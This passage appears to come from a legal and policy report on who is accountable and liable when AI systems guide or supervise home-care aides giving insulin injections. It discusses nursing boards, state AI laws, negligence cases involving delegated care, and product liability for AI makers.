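Even if a trial showed that fewer wrong doses reach patients when an AI watches every injection than when a nurse visits every 90 days, the agency would still have to decide who is accountable for the injections. When a nurse delegates, the law backs up the nurse's accountability through a board that can take away the nurse's license.

### What a license and a board do

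NCSBN publishes a Model Act, a template legislatures can use for their nurse practice acts. It has no legal force until a state adopts it, but it clearly sets out how discipline works. NCSBN (2026) proposed a revised version for its annual meeting in August, and the members adopted it, according to a news release (NCSBN, 2026).

Suppose a nurse delegates an insulin injection to an aide who has never passed a competency check, and the aide injects ten units too many. Under the Model Act, anyone with reasonable cause to suspect a violation, including employers and insurers, must report the nurse to the board. The board can order an evaluation of the nurse's competence and hold a hearing. Its sanctions include a letter of concern, extra training, monitored practice, and revoking the license. The board can suspend the license before any hearing if it has probable cause to believe that the nurse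 broke the rules and that further practice would create an "imminent and serious risk of harm to others".

Suspending a nurse's license protects the nurse's next patient, and a hearing can establish what went wrong. The prospect of either gives the nurse a personal reason to be careful. It also helps the nurse resist an employer's pressure to delegate, because the nurse can reply that their license is at stake.

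The board's powers mostly concern people. It can ask a court to stop a person from practising nursing without a license, or to stop an employer from using such a person. The Model Act doesn't define "person", so it is unclear whether the board could use this power against an agency that uses software as an unlicensed supervisor.

### What could replace them for an AI

An AI has no license or livelihood to lose, but logs, certification and withdrawal of the product could do some of the same work.

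| What accountability does | With a nurse | With an AI | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows fitness in advance | Exam and license | Certification of one version for one task | A public body that certifies AI supervisors |
| Establishes what happened | The board questions the nurse and reads the record | Logs, video and a rerun of the same version | A reliable account of why the model made the error |
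| Removes an unsafe supervisor | Suspension | Withdrawal of the product | Cover for every patient who loses it at once |
| Corrects mistakes | Training and monitored practice | Retraining and a new acceptance test | Little, if the new version passes the whole test |
| Discourages carelessness | The nurse may lose their living | The maker may lose customers | Anything for the AI itself to lose |
| Allows refusal of unsafe work | The nurse declines | The software stops under set conditions | Independence from whoever sets the conditions |

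An investigator could learn more from a good log than from a nurse's memory. If the agency kept the video, the settings and the exact version of the model, the investigator could rerun the model on the same injection 100 times and count how often it approved 18 units instead of 8, which is impossible with a nurse. But if the investigator asks the model why it approved the dose, it will generate a new answer that may have little to do with the cause. Nurses rationalize too, though a board can cross-examine them and compare their account with what colleagues saw.

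Withdrawing an AI product is more thorough than suspending a nurse, because it removes a fault that may be present in thousands of homes. It is also more disruptive. Colleagues can usually cover a suspended nurse's patients, but if a regulator withdrew the AI just before the breakfast injections, all of the agency's aides would lose their supervisor. An agency with no nurses in reserve would have a strong reason to argue that the fault was minor.

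A nurse's ability to refuse instructions is the hardest function to replace. Suppose the agency's managers want fewer alarms because they are tired of paying for on-call nurses. If they told a nurse to ignore doubtful readings, the nurse could refuse and report them to the state. A model might also refuse, but the managers could change its settings or buy a more compliant one.

One proposal would license AI directly. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a position statement approved on February 25, 2026, describes a plan for "digital boards" that would oversee and discipline AI systems much as state boards do with clinicians. These boards could certify systems, which would fill the first gap in the table, and order their removal. But they could not give an AI a reason to fear removal, so any deterrent would have to target the company behind it.

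According to the same statement, Utah has let an AI from the company Doctronic prescribe routine medication refills in a regulatory sandbox, a program that relaxes some rules for a trial. A legislature can therefore authorize software to do a licensed professional's work without first deciding whether software can be accountable. But a routine refill continues a treatment somebody has already chosen, while an AI supervising an injection may have seconds to stop something new from going wrong.

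Medical regulators are considering similar questions. On May 19, 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards announced a workgroup on AI, including its use with limited physician supervision, according to Propelus' *Government Relations Update May 2026* (2026).

### Where the nursing bodies stand

The main nursing bodies all hold that the nurse remains accountable when using AI, but they differ in authority and in what they expect of everyone else.

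The American Nurses Association (ANA) set out its position in *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Stokes, 2022) and republished it in May 2025. It describes technologies as "adjunct to, not replacements for, the nurse's knowledge and skill" and holds nurses accountable "even in instances of system or technology failure". Both phrases come from the association's 2015 code of ethics, written well before current AI models. The ANA accepts that AI may take over mechanical tasks, even dispensing medication, but not a nurse's judgment. It also calls for regulation that would hold developers "morally accountable", but doesn't specify a penalty.

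ANA took up the subject again at a meeting of experts on April 22, 2026, and published the consensus findings (American Nurses Association, 2026). HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the findings keep nurses as the final accountable decision-makers and list automation bias as a primary risk. These two points are in tension. If nurses tend to go along with a machine's errors, making them accountable for the result does not by itself make them better at catching those errors.

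The American Academy of Nursing wants AI to "support, rather than supplant" human wisdom and nurses' clinical judgment. In a February 2026 statement, it called for every organization's AI policy to require a "human in the loop", a person who oversees what the system does. The statement sets no limit on how many patients or alerts that person may have to oversee.

Unlike these professional organizations, the College of Nurses of Ontario is a regulator, so a nurse who ignores its standards risks discipline. The college states in an undated guidance page, *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, that nurses are "ultimately responsible for the decisions they make regarding patient care". It suggests that nurses ask themselves whether they could perform the activity without AI. Alley (2026), a consultant at the college, repeated in February that nurses who use AI remain accountable to the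 college's standards.

Since February 1, 2026, nurses in Ontario have been accountable for everything they enter in a patient's record, including text that AI wrote. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Can Nurses Use Artificial Intelligence Tools to Document Client Care?* says they must check that this text reflects their own assessment, judgment and interventions. A nurse who spent the morning on calls could not honestly confirm that for an injection only the AI watched, so the record would have to show that the AI made the observation.

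Under a new article on emerging technologies in NCSBN's revised Model Act, nurses must become competent with a technology before they use it, and their responsibility to provide competent care "remains even in instances of technological failure". The sensible reading is that nurses need a plan for when the system fails, not that every failure is their fault. The grounds for discipline still include unsafe practice and substandard care, but not a bad result alone.

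The revised definitions of delegation and supervision matter more for live guidance. Delegating now means transferring the authority to do a task "while maintaining accountability of the outcome". Supervision means guidance or oversight "by a qualified nurse", with initial direction and periodic inspection of the actual task. An AI that watches all 365 injections an aide gives in a year is therefore not supervising the aide, while a nurse who gives directions and inspects a few of the injections may be. This makes sense if the purpose of supervision is to have someone answer for errors, though it is odd if the purpose is to catch them.

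*Advancing nursing regulation in the digital era* (Zhong, Spector and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff and the president-elect of the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), describes human oversight as critical but finds it unclear how responsibility for an error is divided between the nurse and the AI. It also notes that the United States has few AI guidelines written for nursing.

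### What the new state laws cover

State legislatures have been slower to protect nurses' judgment than to regulate AI in general. *Regulating at the AI frontier* (2025), by Galatzan, Johnson and colleagues, reviewed AI laws and bills in the 50 states and the District of Columbia as of March 31, 2025. Twelve states had enacted laws relevant to health care, and six of those laws dealt directly with nursing or the delivery of care. But the researchers found protection for nurses' scope of practice or autonomy only in pending bills, in California, Illinois, Maine, Minnesota and Oregon.

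Two of those bills have since become law, and both concern what an AI may call itself. Oregon's H.B. 2748, enacted in 2025, bars nonhuman entities from using nursing titles, according to the Academy's statement. California's A.B. 489, signed in October 2025 and in effect since the start of 2026, prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. A guidance system in California could not tell an aide, "This is Nurse Anna, go ahead and inject," but it could still say, "Dose confirmed, go ahead," and the aide would probably do the same thing.

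Washington's 2026 law goes a little further than protecting the title, because it also reserves practice as a registered nurse for a "human person." None of the three laws states how closely a nurse must oversee an AI that monitors an aide.

Two Minnesota bills, S.F. 2775 and H.F. 2289, would bar a hospital from using technology that limits a nurse's "full exercise of independent professional judgment", including AI used in place of licensed professionals' expertise. They were pending at the time of the review. The wording that Galatzan and colleagues quote covers hospitals and nurses in direct care, so it would not apply to an agency that sends aides to patients' homes.

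The most detailed proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* from 2026, would bar an AI from making delegation decisions, assessing patients or evaluating their responses to care. The AI also could not use a patient's voice or face to infer their mental state for a clinical decision, which would rule out some ways of detecting confusion. A nurse would have to review each output independently before relying on it and record the reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The bill would protect a nurse who refused in good faith to use the AI or to delegate.

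Illinois HB 4804 would also require employers to keep records of how they validated each system, train nurses on its known failures and give them access to the data behind its recommendations. The state could investigate an employer that broke these rules, so the nurse would not be the only one held accountable. The committee hearing set for March 27, 2026, was canceled, and the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee that day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 4804*.

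Federal policy has not filled the gap. Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control reports that the White House's national AI framework of March 20, 2026, did not mention nursing or health care.

California and Maryland already bar insurers from using AI as the sole basis for deciding whether care is medically necessary. A legislature could write a similar rule for supervision, for instance by requiring a nurse to decide what to do after any reading outside the written limits.

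### The case for a person who can lose something

On one view, only someone whom a board can sanction should be the supervisor. A supervisor sometimes has to do what the employer would rather avoid, such as canceling a visit or sending a nurse across the county for one patient. Someone with a license and a conscience has reasons to do it that don't depend on the employer. Patients also can't judge a supervisor's competence, so they rely on a public body to check it and to be able to act if the check was wrong.

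This argument doesn't assume that nurses make fewer mistakes than software. A supporter could accept that the AI reads dose windows better than any nurse and still want a nurse in charge, much as passengers may want a pilot on a plane that can land itself.

The opposing view is that patients need good outcomes and someone to answer for them, but whoever answers for the care need not be what provides it. Automated insulin pumps already adjust doses every few minutes without a nurse approving each change. The pump has no license, but its maker answers to regulators and a clinician decides who should use it. An agency could likewise answer for an AI, since it can lose its own license or its Medicare payments. It also controls staffing, training and the choice of system, which a nurse does not. Punishing a nurse for a fault in software that the agency bought would not fix the software.

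The weakness of this second view is that an organization can be held accountable for a decision even if no one in it felt responsible when making it. It may be fined two years later, after the manager who cut the on-call staff has left the job. The first view relies heavily on the threat of discipline making supervisors more careful, but neither ANA's 2022 statement nor the Academy's offers evidence of how much safer that makes delegated care. If the effect is small, insisting on a licensed supervisor could deprive patients of a system that catches more errors.

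Part of the disagreement disappears when accountability during a visit is separated from accountability afterwards. During the visit, someone must have the authority to decide what to do when something unexpected happens. Afterwards, someone must explain what happened and change whatever caused it. A company can do the second job reasonably well, but its promise to investigate doesn't help an aide who needs an immediate decision about a vomiting patient.

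### The supervisor in name only

When the AI assists a nurse who is watching, both views suggest that the nurse is the supervisor. But the nurse may not be able to do the job. If the 80 tasks that aides do each hour at the agency in the earlier example were all five-minute injections, six or seven would be under way at once, on average. With 11 steps in each injection, the AI would make about 880 judgments an hour, or one every four seconds. A nurse who had to review each judgment and write down a reason, as the Illinois bill seems to require, would fall behind within a minute.

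That nurse would be the supervisor in name but would do little supervising. Galatzan and colleagues warn that nurses can be held responsible for AI outputs that they did not design, don't fully understand or have no authority to override. They add that many nurse practice acts don't account for decisions shared with a machine, so nursing boards may struggle with cases of overreliance. They want boards to distinguish a nurse's misjudgment from a system's failure, but also to keep accountability with the human. An agency could exploit this by making one nurse accountable for hundreds of injections and blaming that nurse whenever the software fails.

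A board could ask whether the nurse had a real chance to prevent the error. It could check whether the nurse saw the dose window with enough time to read it before the aide injected, whether the nurse could stop the task without a manager's approval, and whether the agency had disclosed the system's miss rate. If the answers are no, the findings reflect more on the agency than on the nurse.

Before anything goes wrong, an agency can test whether the nurse is an independent check on the AI. It could record staged errors and mix the ones that the AI wrongly approved into the video that the nurse watches. If the nurse catches most of them, the check is independent. If the nurse approves nearly all of them, the agency needs fewer patients per nurse, or should stop describing the arrangement as supervision by a nurse.

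An on-call nurse can fairly answer for how they handle the calls they receive. Accountability is harder to assign when no one calls. Suppose the system misreads a glucose reading of 64 as 164, the aide injects insulin and the patient collapses. The delegating nurse had assessed the patient, checked the aide and written sound limits, and no one had called the on-call nurse. A board could suspend either nurse, but that would not stop the system from misreading the next meter. The agency could fix that by changing the meter or requiring the aide to read the number aloud, so it makes more sense for the agency to answer for the error.

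The nurse's position changes if there were warnings. If a delegating nurse had seen three misread meters in the log and still relied on the system, that was their own decision, and a board could judge it. The agency also needs to state in writing which of the two nurses reviews the log. Otherwise the delegating nurse may assume the on-call nurse does it, and the on-call nurse, who may cover several agencies, may never have opened it.

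Under the first view, an AI may not supervise alone, whatever its error rate. Under the second, it may if the company answers for the results and an outside body can withdraw the system. But even perfect accountability afterwards would give nobody the authority to make a nursing decision during the visit. Naming a nurse on the paperwork would not solve this if the nurse never watches, takes no calls and can't change the settings. The AI would still be supervising alone, and the agency would only have decided in advance to blame the nurse.

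## What the nurse, the aide and the employer are liable for

A nursing board can suspend a nurse's license, but it can't pay the hospital bill of a patient who received too much insulin. The patient usually has to claim compensation for negligence, which means carelessness that injures someone. No court or nursing board appears to have decided a case about live AI guidance yet, so the best guide is how courts have treated delegated care without AI.

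To win, the patient has to prove four things, each of them more likely than not:

- Duty. The defendant owed the patient reasonable care. An aide, a nurse and an agency that take on a patient's insulin all do.
- Breach. The defendant took less care than a reasonable aide, nurse or agency would have taken in the same position.
- Cause. The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of harm.
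- Harm. The patient suffered an actual injury.

If an aide injects 18 units of insulin instead of 8 but a large breakfast keeps the patient's glucose up, the aide has breached a duty of care but caused no harm, so the patient has no claim. If the patient's daughter secretly gave a dose an hour earlier that would have put the patient in hospital anyway, the patient may be unable to prove that the aide's error caused the harm.

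### Claims against each of them

The aide and the nurse are liable for different mistakes, so a nurse isn't automatically liable for an aide's. *Delegating in Nursing Continues to Be Legal Minefield* gives the example of a patient who falls while an aide helps her to the bathroom. The aide may be liable for handling the patient carelessly. The nurse may be liable for delegating carelessly if, for example, the aide had done this only once before and needed supervision that the nurse didn't provide. StatPearls, a medical reference work, lists common mistakes nurses make when they delegate, including unclear directions, poor follow-through and failing to get the aide's agreement.

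The employer is liable for careless work that its employees do as part of their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This rule, called respondeat superior, depends on employment. The Health Law Firm's *Responsibilities of Nurse Supervisors* (2023) explains that an organization generally isn't liable for a nurse whom the patient or family hired directly. The same reasoning would apply to an aide they hired. If the on-call nurse works for an outside company, that company is normally liable for the nurse's carelessness.

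An agency can also be at fault itself, for example by training aides badly, employing too few nurses or buying guidance software without testing it. In *Philip v. The New York Foundling* (2026), a New York County Supreme Court judge left for trial whether an institution had failed to train and supervise its staff properly.

Some states limit claims against nurses and aides. Under the Revised Code of Washington, nurses who follow the protocols of their delegation authority are immune from liability for what they do in delegating. *RCW 18.88B.070* also protects home care aides who are "accurately following written delegation instructions from a registered nurse". An aide who dials 18 units when the nurse wrote 8 isn't following the instructions accurately, so the protection matters most when the instructions are wrong.

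In Oregon, a nurse who delegates care under the state's nursing law isn't liable for how the other person performs it, unless that person was acting on the nurse's specific instructions or the nurse failed to leave instructions when she should have (FindLaw, *Oregon Revised Statutes Occupations and Professions § 678.036*). None of these provisions mentions the agency. If the aide is immune, a court might still have to decide whether the agency is liable for what the aide did.

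### Cases in which delegated care went wrong

NSO's *Wrongful delegation of patient care to unlicensed assistive personnel* describes a home-care nurse who was sued after delegating a task by phone. An aide called the nurse because a patient's feeding tube had come out overnight and the family didn't want to go to the emergency department. The aide said she had replaced several tubes at a nursing home. The nurse let her try but told her not to restart the feeding. The tube ended up in the abdominal cavity instead of the stomach, the patient's daughter restarted the feeding, and the patient developed peritonitis, a dangerous inflammation of the abdominal lining.

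The family sued the nurse and the agency. NSO's *Defense of Delegation* reports that the defense's own experts thought the nurse would probably lose at trial, so the parties settled. Defending and settling the claim against the nurse alone cost more than $255,000. The nurse had relied on the aide's own account of her experience and had no doctor's order to replace the tube. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Position Statements* say that even licensed nurses should have extra training and demonstrate competence before replacing such a tube.

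The suit in *Roach v. Kelly Health Care* (Oregon Court of Appeals, 1987) was mainly against the agency. Kelly Health Care provided live-in care for Edna Tuson, a confused 87-year-old woman in Portland. It sent nursing assistants, who had 60 hours of training aimed mostly at work in institutions. State rules required home health aides, who had another 60 hours that included safety in the home. An assistant who had been turning Tuson every two hours through the night went to sleep at 6:30 a.m. At 11:30 she found Tuson severely burned on the floor, with her face against a heater.

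The jury sided with the agency, but the appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had kept most of the alleged rule violations from the jury. Oregon required a conference with the supervisor every two weeks and a phone call at least weekly. Kelly's nurses had made two visits. The assistants were unsure whether they answered to Kelly or to nurses from a visiting nurses' association, while Kelly's supervisors thought the association was mainly responsible for nursing care. The court held that a jury could find this divided supervision contributed to the injury. An agency that leaves supervision partly to software and partly to an outside on-call service could create the same confusion.

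The court also held that breaking a rule designed to protect people like the patient is negligence, unless the defendant shows that it acted reasonably. An Oregon agency that replaced a required nurse's visit with an AI would therefore have to show that it acted reasonably, though the patient would still have to prove that the missing visit caused the harm. Washington generally treats a broken rule only as evidence of negligence.

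The case closest to the insulin example is from New York. Wilson Elser's *Hofmann Secures Summary Judgment for Large New York Home Health Agency*, an account by the agency's lawyers, describes a woman with diabetes whose caregiver gave her a fatal overdose of insulin at home. The family argued that the agency should never have let an untrained person give the insulin. A Bronx court dismissed the case before trial, partly because the agency's records showed that the caregiver had long experience and had demonstrated the necessary skills. The family also hadn't explained why the agency should be liable for the caregiver's mistake. If the agency had employed the caregiver as an aide, the family could have proved that liability much more easily, and good records of the aide's competence would have protected the agency less.

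The parties often dispute causation. In *Simone v Blanco* (2026), a 79-year-old woman fell at about four in the morning while her home health aide was in a separate bedroom, and she allegedly died of her injuries. In June 2026 the Appellate Division, Second Department, revived the claims against the aide, the aide's agency and the insurer that had set the care plan. The insurer had failed to show that its alleged negligence did not cause the death. An organization that never enters the home may have to defend the plan it wrote, and an AI's settings could raise the same issue.

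Short staffing can also be a cause of harm. Justia summarizes a case in which an assisted-living resident died of a perforated colon after a nurse gave her only two enemas in three days, although her doctor had ordered three or four a day. The jury put half the fault on the management company for employing too few people. An appeals court found no evidence that short staffing had caused the death, but the Tennessee Supreme Court restored the jury's finding in 2013.

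### The four failures

In the insulin example, live AI guidance can fail in four ways. The next table lists what the patient would have to prove about each defendant's conduct. In each case the patient must also prove that the conduct caused the harm.

| Failure | The aide | The nurse | The employer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed error: the aide dials 18 units instead of 8, and the AI gives no warning | Failed to compare the dial with the written order | Chose an unsuitable aide or patient, or was watching and should have seen the dose | Relied on a system it had not tested for wrong doses |
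| Wrong instruction: the AI names the fast-acting pen when the long-acting one is due | Failed to check the label against the plan | Left an unclear or wrong plan, or heard the instruction and let it stand | Chose, set up or updated the system carelessly |
| Lost connection: the guidance stops midway | Carried on when it was safer to stop, or stopped unsafely | Delegated to someone who couldn't do the task unaided | Had no backup, or hadn't taught aides what to do |
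| Ignored warning: the aide injects after the AI says to stop | Had no good reason to continue | Knew of this warning or earlier ones and did nothing | Let false alarms or long waits teach aides to carry on |

If the aide is an employee and was careless, the agency is normally liable in all four rows and under all three arrangements. The arrangement mainly affects the nurse's position and how much of the blame falls on the agency's own decisions.

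It is fairly easy to prove that an aide was at fault for missing an error, because the aide had the written order and could have read the dose window. The lack of an alarm is a weak excuse for not looking, though it is a better one if the agency told its aides to wait for the system's confirmation and then inject.

If a nurse was watching by video, the patient has to show that a reasonable nurse would have noticed the 18 in time. A nurse watching six other injections at the same time could argue that nobody could have noticed it, which shifts the blame to the agency that gave her so many to watch. If the nurse was only on call and nobody called her, the patient has almost no claim against her and would have to look instead at what the delegating nurse did before the visit.

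If the AI supervised alone, the lack of supervision by a nurse becomes part of the claim. FindLaw's copy of Washington's delegation statute lists supervising the aide among the delegating nurse's duties. A nurse who left all supervision to software could therefore have failed to follow the protocols that her immunity from liability depends on.

The agency can dispute that its AI caused the harm. Suppose it previously offered aides a phone number and a nurse's visit every 90 days, then added an AI that catches 60% of wrong doses. If the AI misses one, the agency can argue that the old arrangement would have missed it too. That argument is strong if the AI was purely an addition, but weak if the agency cut the nurse's visits when it bought the system, or if aides stopped checking because they trusted it. In those cases, the patient can compare what happened with the care that the AI replaced.

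The aide's liability depends on when the connection drops. Before the needle goes in, the aide has time to stop and phone the nurse. After that, the law makes allowances for people who must act in a sudden emergency. The agency can't expect the same allowance, because connections drop often enough that it should have planned for this.

If the aide could inject safely only with prompts, the nurse was careless to delegate the injection, and a lost connection turns that mistake into an injury. An outage cuts off both the AI and a nurse watching over the same internet link, while an on-call nurse may still be reachable by phone. Even an agency that pays for the closest supervision therefore needs a second way to reach the nurse. If the AI supervised alone, the patient has a strong argument that the agency should have given the aide a nurse to call.

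### Following the system and ignoring it

Following the AI's instructions is evidence that an aide acted reasonably, but it isn't a complete defense. Its weight depends on what else the aide could see. If the AI tells the aide to use the fast-acting insulin pen but the plan on the refrigerator lists the long-acting one, a trained aide should notice the conflict. If someone entered the wrong pen in the nurse's plan and the AI repeated the error, the aide had no conflict to notice, and the claim is instead against whoever made the entry or should have checked it.

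Courts have faced a similar question about nurses who follow doctors' orders. In a guide to nurses' duty to question such orders, the law firm Parsons Behle cites *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. After a hospital put a cast on a patient's broken leg, his toes became swollen, dark and finally cold, and he lost the leg below the knee. He argued that the nurses should have reported these changes or, if they did, that others should have acted, and the jury found for him. If a doctor's order doesn't always protect a nurse from liability, software's instructions are unlikely to protect an aide. But the law would expect less of the aide, who is trained to read a label but not to notice that a correctly labeled insulin is a poor choice for this patient.

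Washington's immunity for aides applies to written instructions from a registered nurse, so it probably wouldn't cover an instruction that the AI made up. An aide would have a better claim to immunity if the system read the nurse's own words aloud. Oregon's statute would tend to protect a nurse who left a clear plan that the AI contradicted. A nurse whose only instruction was "do whatever the system tells you" might lose that protection, since a court could treat those words as a specific instruction or as a failure to give any.

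If a nurse is watching when the AI names the wrong pen, the aide may take her silence as agreement, which makes her harder to defend. An on-call nurse is liable only if the aide calls, and then for the advice she gives. If the AI is the aide's only supervisor and it contradicts the written plan, the aide has to choose which to follow with nobody to ask. A jury might blame the agency more than the aide for that situation.

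Ignoring a correct warning is strong evidence against the aide, but it isn't conclusive. The aide may have rechecked the window, seen 8 units and concluded that the alarm was false. If 73% of alarms were false, as in the earlier example, the aide's lawyer would want to tell the jury. The patient's lawyer could reply that checking an alarm takes only a few seconds. The warning must also be about what caused the harm. If the AI warned about the dose, but the dose was right and the patient's glucose fell because she didn't finish her breakfast, ignoring the warning didn't cause the harm.

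The agency normally remains liable for an aide who disobeys the system, because employers are generally liable for what employees do on the job, even when they do it badly. The agency may also be at fault itself if it knew that aides had stopped responding to alarms, or if it had only one nurse on call and an aide put the injection pen down, waited 15 minutes for that nurse, and then gave up and injected.

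A nurse who watches an aide ignore a warning has to try to stop the injection. If the nurse was on call, the patient would have to show that the system alerted her and that she responded too slowly to hold her liable. If the AI was supervising alone, nobody could have intervened, so the agency's liability would depend on whether it should have allowed the AI to do so.

An aide can be at fault for obeying a wrong instruction from the AI or for disobeying a correct one. An agency can make this fairer by telling aides to stop and call a nurse whenever the AI's instruction conflicts with the written order. An aide who does so has a good defense whether or not the AI was right. The rule works only if a nurse answers, so it can't help when the AI supervises alone.

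### Whether the employer's policy protects the nurse

An agency's written policy that AI guidance counts as supervision may not protect a nurse who relies on it. The Texas Board of Nursing holds that a nurse's duty to the patient overrides any employer's policy or doctor's order. The board's position statements, which now include one on AI, don't have the force of law, but its position on this duty rests on a court decision, *Lunsford v. Board of Nurse Examiners* (1983).

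According to the Texas Board of Nursing, a man with severe chest pain arrived at a small rural hospital with a friend. Nurse Lunsford told the friend to drive him to a larger hospital 24 miles away, and he died five miles into the drive. She argued that the doctor on duty, who never saw the man, had told her the man needed to go there, and that hospital policy was to transfer heart attack patients. The court upheld the board's sanction. She knew enough to recognize the danger, so she had a duty to assess the man, try to stabilize him and alert other staff. The policy also called for an ambulance, so she hadn't fully followed it.

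*Lunsford* was a disciplinary case. Liability for negligence depends on a slightly different question, whether it was reasonable to rely on the policy. A nurse can't test guidance software herself, so if the agency says it has tested the system on insulin pens and gives her the results, she can reasonably believe it until the log or her own experience gives her reason to doubt it.

Nurses who break their employer's policies face a greater risk of liability. The family in the feeding-tube case accused the nurse of ignoring the agency's policies on delegation and supervision, and NSO warns that not knowing a policy is no defense.

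A Texas nurse who objects to an assignment can ask for "safe harbor", a review by other nurses of whether the assignment would breach her duty to the patient. If she follows the procedure, which includes notifying her supervisor when she receives the assignment, the board can't discipline her for accepting it. The patient can still sue her, though a written objection would help show that the decision was the agency's.

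### Recordings as evidence

In the feeding-tube case, the nurse said she had told the aide not to restart the feed, but the daughter denied that anyone had told her to wait. If the aide had worn a camera with a microphone, the recording might have shown whether the aide passed the message on. It could have helped the nurse on that point, but it could also have proved that she had let an aide replace the tube.

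Recordings can also help to prove cause. In NSO's *Medication error in the home healthcare setting resulting in the patients death*, a home-care nurse gave a patient 20 milliliters of a heart drug instead of 20 milligrams (2 milliliters). Toxicology tests revealed the overdose, and the nurse recognized her mistake when the agency interviewed her and went through the medicines. An insulin overdose can be harder to prove afterwards because the body breaks insulin down. A clear picture of the dose window showing 18 instead of the correct 8 would provide much of the missing evidence, and one showing 8 could clear an aide blamed for an overdose.

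Records of earlier visits may matter more than the recording of the injury. In the Oregon case, a visiting nurse and one of Kelly's assistants had put chairs against Tuson's bed to keep her from getting out. The assistant never told Kelly or wrote it down. The court cleared one nursing supervisor partly because nothing showed that she knew about the problem. Cameras would have recorded the chairs. A supervisor who watched the video could have ordered a bed with rails, and one who had access but never watched it would have found it harder to say that she couldn't have known. A patient's lawyer will also ask for months of records of alarms, overrides and misread meters to show that the agency had notice of a fault.

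An agency can usually delete recordings on a sensible schedule, subject to the rules on keeping medical records. But once it expects a claim, it generally has to preserve the evidence, and if it doesn't, a court may let the jury assume that the missing video was unfavorable to the agency. It should also keep the alarm log, the settings and the model version, because the video alone doesn't show what alerts or instructions the aide received.

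A recording can make an error look more obvious than it was at the time. A lawyer can freeze the frame in which the dial reads 18, although the aide or the watching nurse may have seen it for half a second. The written record is weaker evidence if the software drafted it, so each side should be able to compare it with the original video.

Washington generally requires everyone in a private conversation to consent before anyone records it, and its courts normally exclude recordings made without that consent. A patient's consent to delegation doesn't cover recording, and a daughter who walks into the kitchen hasn't consented to either. If an agency forgets to ask, it could be unable to use the recording to defend its aide in court.

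## What the maker of the system is liable for

Even if the nurse delegates carefully and the agency tests its system, a fault in the guidance software can lead to an insulin overdose. The patient may then have a claim against the software's maker, either for negligence, as with the aide or the nurse, or under product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. Much of product liability is strict, which means the patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

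US law recognizes three kinds of defect:

- Manufacturing defect. One copy differs from what the maker intended, such as a pair of smart glasses that leaves the factory with its camera out of focus.
- Design defect. Every copy has the fault, such as software that confirms a dose while a thumb covers half the window.
- Failure to warn. The maker didn't tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about, such as a high miss rate in dim rooms.

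Most claims about live AI guidance would concern design or warnings, because a model that reads 18 as 8 is usually the same model every other customer has. Courts in some states ask whether the design was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide use this test against ChatGPT in *Raine v. OpenAI*, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Courts in other states ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. That test would suit the insulin patient, whose expert could point out that the software could have refused to confirm any dose it couldn't read clearly. A single misreading proves little on its own, since no design catches every error.

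### Whether software is a product

These rules help the patient only if the software counts as a product. If it is a service, the patient generally has to prove negligence. Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software and other intangible goods as products, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains.

Older cases about printed information show why it is hard to say whether the maker of an AI system is strictly liable for its guidance. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, so the publisher wasn't strictly liable for its errors. Other courts had treated faulty aeronautical charts as products, but the *Winter* court distinguished charts as technical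 tools, like a compass. Live AI guidance resembles a chart when it reads a dose window, but is closer to the encyclopedia when it answers an aide's question about how to store insulin.

In the leading ruling on AI, a federal court in Florida made a similar distinction. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and in May 2025 the court let her product claims proceed. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025), the court treated the app as a product so long as the defect lay in its design, not in the ideas or expressions within it. By that reasoning, a patient would have a stronger claim over the system's alarm threshold or its handling of a hidden dial than over the wording of an answer.

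Other courts don't have to follow the ruling in *Garcia*, and no jury decided whether the design was defective. The parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case in January 2026 (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). In a group of consolidated cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and the question is still open, according to the National Law Review. AEI, a think tank that favors free markets, has published an argument that the First Amendment protects what chatbots say, which would defeat most negligence claims too. That defense would be harder to make for software that an agency buys to read a dial.

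### The federal bills

Congress could settle the developer's liability by statute. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems, including those used in health care, as products under federal law, according to Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill*. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling something defective and unreasonably dangerous.

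They would have four years to sue, including over harm that happened before the law passed, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks could be unfair to developers. Bexis (2025), who writes from the defense side, objects that the bill's findings seem to draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill only as introduced, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

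The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, but some later drafts go further. In June 2026, two House members proposed a three-year override of state laws on AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Product liability is mostly state law, so an injured patient would need to know whether such an override covered it.

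In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A patient receiving insulin would typically be a third party, because the agency buys the system. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI companies' liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

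### Warning the nurse instead of the aide

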